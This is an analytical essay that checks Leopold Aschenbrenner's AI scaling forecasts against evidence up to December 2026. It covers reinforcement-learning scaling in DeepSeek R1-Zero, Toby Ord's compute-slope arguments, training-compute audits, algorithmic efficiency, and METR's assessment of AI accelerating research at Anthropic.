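In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems and ran tests on computer code. It gave a reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the others in its group:

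advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we leave out the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, with limits on how much the model can change at once. If all 16 answers are right or all wrong, the group provides no signal.

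Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it took the most common of several answers. The reward did not favour long answers, but the model's answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. This is close to what Aschenbrenner had predicted.

The amount of training was also small. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 hours of GPU time (a GPU is the type of chip used for this work). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining the base model took 2,664,000 hours on the same type of chip. Reinforcement learning therefore added 3.8% to the GPU time, or 0.02 orders of magnitude. No developer could have gained 62 points from 3.8% more pretraining, whether reinforcement learning revealed abilities the base model already had or created new ones.

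The benefit varied widely between tasks. DeepSeek followed R1-Zero with R1, which had further training to make it readable and generally helpful. R1 scored 80% on AIME, compared with 39% for the ordinary chat version of DeepSeek-V3, and 66% compared with 36% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. It did slightly worse than V3 on a test of following formatting instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it scored only 49% compared with 42%. DeepSeek attributed the small gain there to a shortage of reinforcement-learning data for engineering tasks. A multiplier based on AIME would therefore greatly overstate how much closer R1 had come to doing an engineer's job.

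### Two slopes on OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's AIME score, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer questions (inference compute). Both showed a steady rise on a logarithmic scale. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared the slopes and found that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take twice as many orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000 instead of 100.

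A later OpenAI chart, which also covers o1's successor o3, roughly confirms this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the two charts give 15.5 to 16.5 points per order of magnitude, so a 60-point gain would take a factor of 4,300 to 7,400, for which Ord's 10,000 is a fair rounding.

The slope for inference applies to longer reasoning, and other ways of using more tokens can improve scores much less. When OpenAI had o1 write 1,000 answers to each problem and used a learned scoring function to rank them, its AIME score rose from 74% to 93%. This was a gain of 19 points for three orders of magnitude, compared with 60 points for two orders of magnitude of longer reasoning. Part of the difference is that a model at 74% has less room to improve.

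Ord argues that even the first reasoning models owed most of their gains to longer answers. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with its likely base, Sonnet 3.6. At the same answer length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. But it could make good use of answers about 30 times as long, which improved its performance much more.

Ord then equates a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly one GPT generation, with a thousandfold increase in inference compute, and therefore with a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He cites Jones and a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI for the first step, but Jones's exchange rate gives a factor of 15 × 15 = 225 instead of 1,000. Squaring 225, as Ord squares 1,000, gives about 50,000 for reinforcement learning, which is a twentieth of his figure but would still be a very poor return.

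### Replies to Ord

When Ord posted his essay online as *How well does RL scale?* (2025), one commenter objected to his explanation of the shallow slope. Ord had pointed out that reinforcement learning gives a model far less information per operation than next-token prediction does, because a long answer may only be marked right or wrong as a whole. The commenter argued that if this disadvantage is a constant factor, it shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope.

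Growing answer length could explain part of the slope. Ord noted that R1-Zero's average answer grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps *n*, the compute per step also grows with *n*, and total compute grows with *n*². A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the slope even if the model learns as much from each step as before. The commenter guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining for the same gain, instead of Ord's 3. At 2, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, instead of a million times as much. Developers could limit the growth in length, which would make the slope steeper.

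Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning raises the level at which longer reasoning stops helping. The base version of a model would not catch up with the trained version however long it reasoned, so the two kinds of compute are not interchangeable. Ord largely agreed, but said that developers can get most of the benefit only by paying for long answers every time someone uses the model. The commenter expected customers to accept higher prices, because further reinforcement learning would let models do longer and more valuable tasks. Ord answered that most consumers who pay about a dollar a day would not pay a thousand, though some business uses, such as coding, might support much higher prices.

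This exchange weakens the comparison of slopes. If reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning useful, the two are complements, and part of the gain on the inference chart depends on the earlier training. Ord's slopes are a good guide to how much o1 would have improved with another order of magnitude of reinforcement learning or inference compute, but they don't show how much each contributed to the performance o1 already had.

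*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies instead that even if spending on compute levels off as a share of the economy, algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute still grows by an order of magnitude every 1.6 years. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects progress to stop, but it assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year. If many efficiency gains depend on training runs getting larger, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggests, that rate would fall too.

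### How far the curves can be extended

Ord assumed that OpenAI's straight lines were the middle of an S-shaped curve. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that such a curve fitted their own reinforcement-learning runs better than a power law did:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems solved after reinforcement learning with compute C. R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 80% for A and 1 for B, a run that uses a tenth of C_mid reaches about 25%. The next three tenfold increases add about 25, 25 and 5 points. The gain from an order of magnitude more reinforcement learning compute therefore varies, even for one model on one test.

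Researchers can rarely tell how close a run is to its ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the S-curve and a straight line in log compute both fit the data almost perfectly, because the plateau appears only late in training, beyond the compute most researchers have. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, and predictions for coding and planning varied more. A forecast that extends a curve by several orders of magnitude, whether to predict a millionfold requirement or years of steady gains, goes far beyond that range.

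The curve also depends on the base model. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size rises predictably with the compute available for training. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), most scaling laws for post-training treat the starting model as fixed, so they cannot show how more pretraining would change the curve. That paper's experiments use chess, where a program can verify every move. No one has measured the effect of pretraining on the curve for leading language models, so a separate yearly rate for reinforcement learning is mostly guesswork.

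The benefits of very long reasoning are similarly uncertain. Ord noted in 2026 that the usual scaling charts stop short of current context limits, such as the million tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He has also asked whether an AI model benefits as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the time. Aschenbrenner's table equates a million tokens with months of human work, which holds only if the answer is roughly yes.

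### A catch-up that can happen only once

Compute for reinforcement learning grew so quickly at first because it started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustration, o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, and o3's used 10%. That tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

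Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, because 1 + 1 becomes 1 + 10. At the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports, a developer would need slightly more than a year to reach that total, and all the added compute would have to go to reinforcement learning. Ord estimated in November 2025 that reinforcement learning compute had already grown about a millionfold (6 orders of magnitude), while total training compute had at most doubled (0.3 orders of magnitude).

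The catch-up therefore gave developers large gains at almost no cost, but they cannot repeat it. If it added one order of magnitude of effective compute to a trend of one order a year, every later milestone would arrive a year earlier, but progress would then return to the old rate. A forecaster who fitted a line through the catch-up years would expect the faster rate to continue. This is a risk now because capability indices have risen faster since 2024.

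Ord expected cheap increases in reinforcement learning to produce one or two more jumps in reasoning before costs became prohibitive. He may have been too pessimistic about what comes after. A commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning can teach skills that ordinary text does not contain, and that developers are running out of text for pretraining. They may therefore use most of their compute for reinforcement learning even if its returns on AIME are poor. Their total budget would still limit how fast reinforcement learning could grow.

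### Where to book the gains

R1-Zero shows how much the counting method matters. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining. The table shows different ways to add the gain from reasoning.

| What the forecaster counts | Multiplier | Orders added | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|
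| Compute for reinforcement learning | 1.04 | 0.02 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Post-training gain, using Epoch AI's central estimate for early reasoning models | 10 | 1.0 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Longer answers, converted at Jones's rate | 12 | 1.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| All of these multiplied together | about 120 | 2.1 | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |

Counting only the training compute accurately measures how much compute was used but misses nearly all of the benefit. Epoch AI tried to measure the benefit and estimated a factor of 10, but that estimate comes from other models and has a wide range. The conversion from Hex starts with the growth in R1-Zero's answers from 500 to 9,000 tokens, a factor of 18, and leaves out any improvement at a fixed length. Its result is so close to Epoch AI's figure mostly by luck. Multiplying everything together counts the longer reasoning twice, because Epoch AI compared models at the lengths they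 wrote.

The least misleading choice is to count the operations used for reinforcement learning in C, since they are training compute by definition, and only the remaining benefit in U. For R1-Zero, a tenfold gain would still leave 9.6 for U, so the gain would be almost entirely unhobbling. If a later model made the same tenfold gain but used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, C would double and U would be only 5, so the gain would come partly from more compute.

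Inference compute should stay out of the sum, because training happens once, while inference happens at every use. At two operations per parameter per token, a 9,000-token answer from R1-Zero takes about 6.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. About five billion answers of that length would use as much compute as the whole training run. With 500-token answers, it would take 92 billion. A popular chatbot could produce five billion answers quickly.

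A forecaster can instead state the length of reasoning for each total. If Jones's rate held for language models, the same model's total would, without further training, be 1.7 orders of magnitude higher with 100,000 tokens per answer than with 1,000.

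## Did training compute and algorithmic efficiency grow as projected?

A year after Aschenbrenner published his projections, training compute and algorithmic efficiency both seemed roughly on schedule. By December 2026, the compute used to train a typical leading model had probably fallen behind his projections, while algorithmic efficiency had probably moved ahead of them.

### An audit after one year

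In June 2025, an independent auditor checked the essay against public data. For training compute, the auditor started from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 and added half an order of magnitude a year:

trend = 2.1 × 10²⁵ × 10^(0.5t)

where t is the number of years since March 2023. The auditor compared this with Epoch AI's estimates for newer models. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was about 0.4 orders above the trend, which implies roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 were 0.2 to 0.5 orders below it. Claude Opus 4 was 0.24 below, on an estimate that the auditor called speculative. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, was 0.76 below.

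The auditor was almost certainly wrong to argue that counting optimiser updates and communication between chips would multiply Behemoth's compute by 2 to 6, which might put it close to the trend. The usual six operations per parameter per token do leave these out, but a developer updates the parameters only once per batch, which can contain millions of tokens, so the extra arithmetic per token is tiny. Communication takes time but isn't arithmetic. The same correction would also have to apply to GPT-4, which would leave the gap unchanged.

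To estimate the gain in algorithmic efficiency since GPT-4, the auditor multiplied the gains from better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), mixture-of-experts networks and better data. The result was a factor of about 3.5 with cautious values and about 10 with the most optimistic published ones. The auditor sensibly left out techniques that make chips run faster without reducing the number of operations.

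Over the 27 months from GPT-4's release to June 2025, where the audit's data ends, these factors come to 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, a little below the projected half order. The auditor spread them over 15 months instead, which gives 0.4 to 0.8 orders a year, and concluded that efficiency was on track. The inputs are also doubtful. One commenter pointed out that researchers publish many optimisers with large claimed savings, but developers adopt few of them for big runs.

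The auditor also estimated that unhobbling added 0.56 orders a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9. This estimate combines gains of 2 to 5 times from new training methods with gains of 1 to 3 times from tools, scaffolding and other changes at the time of use. The midpoints of those ranges multiply to about 7, or 0.85 orders, so the 0.56 estimate must include a discount for overlaps and failures, but the auditor doesn't show how large it is. Some of the evidence also isn't in units of compute. For example, the auditor cites the increase in R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0% as a 4.5-fold jump, but this ratio of scores doesn't measure how much pretraining would have had the same effect.

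A more basic problem with the audit's verdict that unhobbling was on schedule is that Aschenbrenner never gave a schedule for it. The auditor quotes him as projecting another half order of magnitude a year from unhobbling, "though with wide error bars", but *From GPT-4 to AGI* contains no such figure. The auditor also summarizes the essay as having three drivers of half an order each that "stack" to about one order a year, but they would add up to 1.5. One order is the correct total only because Aschenbrenner left unhobbling out of it.

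### Training compute by the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner's trend, extended to November 2026, reaches 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 68 times GPT-4's training compute, or 1.8 orders of magnitude more. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had used considerably less. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has only 4.8 times GPT-4's compute, an increase of 0.7 orders of magnitude.

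Anthropic gave a ceiling of 10²⁶ rather than a measurement. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose this number because it is the threshold for a frontier model under AI safety laws in California and New York. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the ceiling covers all of training, including reinforcement learning and other post-training.

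The word "most" allows for some larger models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and he uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. That would still be about half an order of magnitude below the trend.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Trend at that date | Orders from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
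| Grok 3, February 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, mid-2025 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 × 10²⁶ (Nesov's guess) | 8.9 × 10²⁶ | −0.5 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²⁶ in January, 1.4 × 10²⁷ in November | below −0.7 to below −1.2 |

Anthropic may not be typical. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their data. Leading labs usually keep their training compute secret, so another developer may be much closer to the trend. Epoch AI's long-run trend for leading models, which rests largely on outside estimates, gives around 10²⁷ FLOP for spring 2026, slightly above Aschenbrenner's figure. Kaplan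 says that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. If the same is true of other companies, the recent end of Epoch's trend is also too high.

Nesov's earlier guess shows how an estimate can go wrong. He had thought that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in an 8-bit number format. Chips run 8-bit arithmetic at least twice as fast as the older 16-bit kind, but with less precision, and a FLOP count doesn't distinguish between them. After the disclosure, he thought it more likely that Anthropic had used 16-bit arithmetic on about half as many chips as he had assumed.

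Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so there is still time for a larger model. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This would be 1.9 orders of magnitude above GPT-4, just under the 2 that Aschenbrenner thought very likely. He also called 3 orders plausible, and his headline total of 5 seems to require them, but reaching 3 would take a run 14 times as large as the one Nesov expects. Nothing public suggests that anyone will train such a model by the end of 2027.

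### Owning compute and using it on one model

The shortfall doesn't mean that companies are short of chips. xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in July 2024. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a training run gets 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them finish 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days:

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds

Leading developers could therefore have trained much larger models than most of those Anthropic released in 2026. Cluster size is a poor guide to how much compute a model's training used. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Llama 4 was training on more than 100,000 H100s, but a reader of the 2025 audit pointed out that the Llama 4 models had used only 32,000. Before Anthropic's disclosure, another analyst guessed from the company's total compute supply that Mythos was trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

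Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" in AI research. According to 机器之心, he says companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The count for any one model leaves out some of this compute. If a company runs a thousand small experiments to find a better training method, the final model's C excludes the compute they used, and the improvement appears in A. The same can happen when a small model learns from a large one's outputs, unless the developer adds part of the large model's training compute to the small model's total.

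Aschenbrenner's terms for training compute and algorithmic efficiency are not fully independent, because algorithmic efficiency depends on how much compute a company uses for research. Research compute can keep growing while the compute per model stays flat. Kaplan suggests that a developer might stay at the frontier with no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, as AI makes research more productive.

### Has efficiency made up the difference?

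On the sixfold estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, efficiency grew by 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, well above Aschenbrenner's half order. The researchers first gave every model an ability score and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

where a is the model's ability, d the benchmark's difficulty and s how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50%. With s = 2, a model one unit better gets 88%. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, puts models from different years on one scale even if they never took the same test. Efficiency growth is then the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given ability.

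This definition of "algorithmic" is broad enough to include some of what Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling. A single ability score also hides differences between companies' models. For example, Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

The paper's estimate for the trend in ability is 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The rate of efficiency growth is much less certain, with an interval from Epoch AI of twofold to fiftyfold a year. Calculating efficiency also requires each model's training compute, which outsiders often have to guess. If they overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of 3, they understate its efficiency by the same factor, or about half an order of magnitude.

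Rumours from inside the companies put the gain at tenfold a year, though Davidson suspects that growth in training compute inflates the figure slightly.

The table applies two of the published rates to a model released in November 2026 with 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, the highest figure consistent with Anthropic's statement about a typical Claude. All figures are changes since GPT-4, in orders of magnitude.

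| | Aschenbrenner's trend | Ho and colleagues' 2024 rate | *Rosetta Stone* rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Effective compute | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

At the sixfold rate, efficiency makes up for nearly all of the shortfall in compute. But this total includes some post-training gains and Aschenbrenner's does not, so the comparison overstates how accurate his projection was. Ho and colleagues' 2024 rate excludes post-training, but it comes from models released up to 2023 and would miss any acceleration since then. By Aschenbrenner's definition, the total for a typical Claude is probably between the totals these two rates give, and therefore behind his projection. For Fable 5, Nesov's guess would add half an order of magnitude to the compute row.

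This is consistent with Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Aschenbrenner expected compute and algorithmic efficiency to contribute about equally to the trend, with compute contributing slightly more in his best guess. His forecast of their combined growth may turn out to be nearly right, even though he was wrong about each of them.

### Spending limits and the data wall

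Developers could have afforded to train larger models. At an assumed price of $2 per hour for an H100 running at the same 40% of full speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. A run on the November 2026 trend line would cost about $1.9 billion, which the largest companies could afford, but a run at the third order of magnitude, with a thousand times GPT-4's compute, would cost about $29 billion. Newer chips would lower the cost, but a company would still need a strong reason to spend so much on one model when better methods were improving its models for less money.

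A larger model also costs more each time someone uses it, and developers may choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心.

Aschenbrenner considered data the more serious threat. Developers were already training on much of the useful text on the internet, and he warned that this "data wall" could stop pretraining from scaling. He estimated that Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, contains about 30 trillion tokens after simple removal of duplicates. Training on the same text repeatedly helps at first, but the benefit fades.

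A common rule of thumb drawn from the Chinchilla scaling law is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so under this rule the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, and ten times the compute needs about 3.2 times as much text.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens at 20 per parameter |
|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 8 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion |
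| 1.4 × 10²⁷ (trend in November 2026) | 68 trillion |
| 2.1 × 10²⁸ (3 orders above GPT-4) | 260 trillion |

Mixture-of-experts models need more training tokens per active parameter than dense models do. Nesov's revised guess for an Opus 4 model is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens. Training would then take 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below Anthropic's ceiling, and would use nearly all of Aschenbrenner's 30 trillion tokens.

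The data wall has not stopped progress, partly because training runs for models like these stayed small enough for the text that existed. Developers also got more out of their text by filtering it better, and they added synthetic data. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better data can help a great deal, at least in small runs. Pretraining also kept improving. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 fell faster that year than before.

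Reinforcement learning also eases the data shortage, because models learn from text they generate themselves. It provides plenty of training in mathematics and coding, but much less in work that can't be graded automatically.

The next generation of models will be a better test. Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the coming Anthropic run implies 71 trillion training tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and 122 trillion at 60. A developer would have to get most of those tokens from synthetic text, repeated data or material from outside the public web.

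### AI that speeds up AI research

Aschenbrenner expected AI to speed up research dramatically only after AGI. There is now evidence of a smaller acceleration before that point.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limit this estimate to well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

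The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

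If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires more than doubling algorithmic progress, the part that researchers control. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose compute and algorithms each contributed 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, for a total of 1. To reach 2 with compute still contributing 0.5, algorithms must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

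Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, a twofold to threefold increase in progress needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models multiply their work by about 12. Self-reports are weak evidence, but other signs also suggest a large effect. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

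Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that experiment compute probably did not stay constant. When a company's researchers get more done, it has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress through labour alone then takes 3.5 times as much labour, but if both inputs grow together, each only has to double. On this account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

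His argument doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can run far more experiments without training larger models. But he infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, instead assumes that only labour sped up. Quarterly figures on how much compute Anthropic gave its researchers would largely settle the question. Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but a snapshot can't show whether growth accelerated.

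Another objection is that the acceleration may be a one-off. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of posts, points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, its progress would continue at the new rate without accelerating further.

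This would help to explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since OpenAI's faster progress is already in the earlier period. METR offers two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The rival reading is also compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but it fits later evidence less well. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump followed by the old rate could explain the public models alone, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is good evidence that the faster pace has lasted, but it is not good evidence that AI caused it.

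Davidson thinks the report shows that AI can double the pace of research before a shortage of compute for experiments holds it back, which some economists had doubted. He thinks the shortage may still limit research later. Progress could also slow if many improvements depend on ever larger training runs, although METR foresaw no such bottleneck over the next year.

A lasting acceleration could affect Aschenbrenner's total more than the missing compute does. In the table above, a typical Claude of November 2026 is 2.3 to 3.5 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4, with a little over a year of his forecast remaining. At one order a year, the total at the end of 2027 would be 3.4 to 4.6, short of his best guess of 5. At two orders a year, it would be 4.5 to 5.7. The second calculation assumes that a doubling on Anthropic's index means twice as many orders of magnitude gained per year, which nobody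 has shown.

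## Did the projected abilities arrive, and which gains brought them?

By December 2026, AI models had matched or passed experts on many hard questions, especially in mathematics. They could not yet work alone for weeks or do the whole job of an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner's deadline for these abilities is the end of 2027, almost thirteen months away. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are the first good public evidence of how much of the improvement came from better base models and how much from post-training.

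### Four predictions, a year before the deadline

Aschenbrenner expected models that rival PhDs and other experts, and in mathematics they have gone further. OpenAI reports that one of its models began producing groundbreaking mathematical results, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In December 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology that few PhDs could hope to settle. Mathematics is the most favourable case, however, because a program can check many of the answers, which lets developers train on them. Developers can't do the same with a biologist's hunch about which experiment to run next, because no program can check it.

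He also expected models to use a computer as an employee would. This has come true for programming, but the evidence on other office work is thinner. At OpenAI, researchers run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. These agents edit files, run commands and monitor training runs, which is a large part of what an engineer does at a computer. The remote worker in the essay also has to handle ordinary office software, and success with code is weak evidence that a model can use an accounts system designed for someone with a mouse.

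OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives the most direct figures on independent work. It estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An agent that fails half the time can evidently still be worth a lot of money, since the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest users' bills at $23,000 a day.

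A success rate of 46% over a few hours is a long way from weeks of independent work. Suppose a two-week project of 80 hours consists of 27 steps of three hours each, that every step must succeed, and that the agent cannot recover from a failure. The chance of finishing is

0.46²⁷ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or less than one in a billion. To finish half of such projects, the agent would have to succeed at 97.5% of the steps. Between March and October the odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.9. If they rise by the same factor every seven months, the success rate will be about 87% in December 2027, and the agent will finish roughly one project in forty. Real agents do better than this because they can notice a mistake and try again. On the other hand, researchers probably give agents the tasks they expect to go well, so an average step of a real project may be harder than the tasks behind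 the 46%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, because a supervisor can correct an agent halfway through, and being able to do a task is a lower standard than doing it reliably.

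Aschenbrenner used "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do an AI researcher's job. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three months after his deadline. The company says people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Well-defined tasks leave out these parts of the job. Even so, OpenAI's target makes his date look much less eccentric than it did in 2024. OpenAI also met its intern goal in the month it had promised, by its own measurements.

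| Prediction for the end of 2027 | State in late 2026 | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as good as an expert's | New results in mathematics; less clear where programs cannot check answers | Largely met |
| Uses a computer like an employee | Routine in programming and experiments | Partly met |
| Works alone for weeks | 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours; some tasks of a few days under direction | Not met |
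| Does an AI researcher's whole job | People still choose problems and judge results | Not met |

Small differences near the deadline will be difficult to judge. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who evaluate public models at METR, say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One reason is that METR's time horizons depend on how long tasks take people, and those times are uncertain. When ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours, one working week, could then be 17 hours or 92. If the doubling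 time is steady, the date on which models reach any given task length would be off by 1.2 doubling times.

### Abilities rose faster from 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and GPT-4o scored only 128.3 fourteen months later. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reached 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-5.2 reached 152.0 a year after that.

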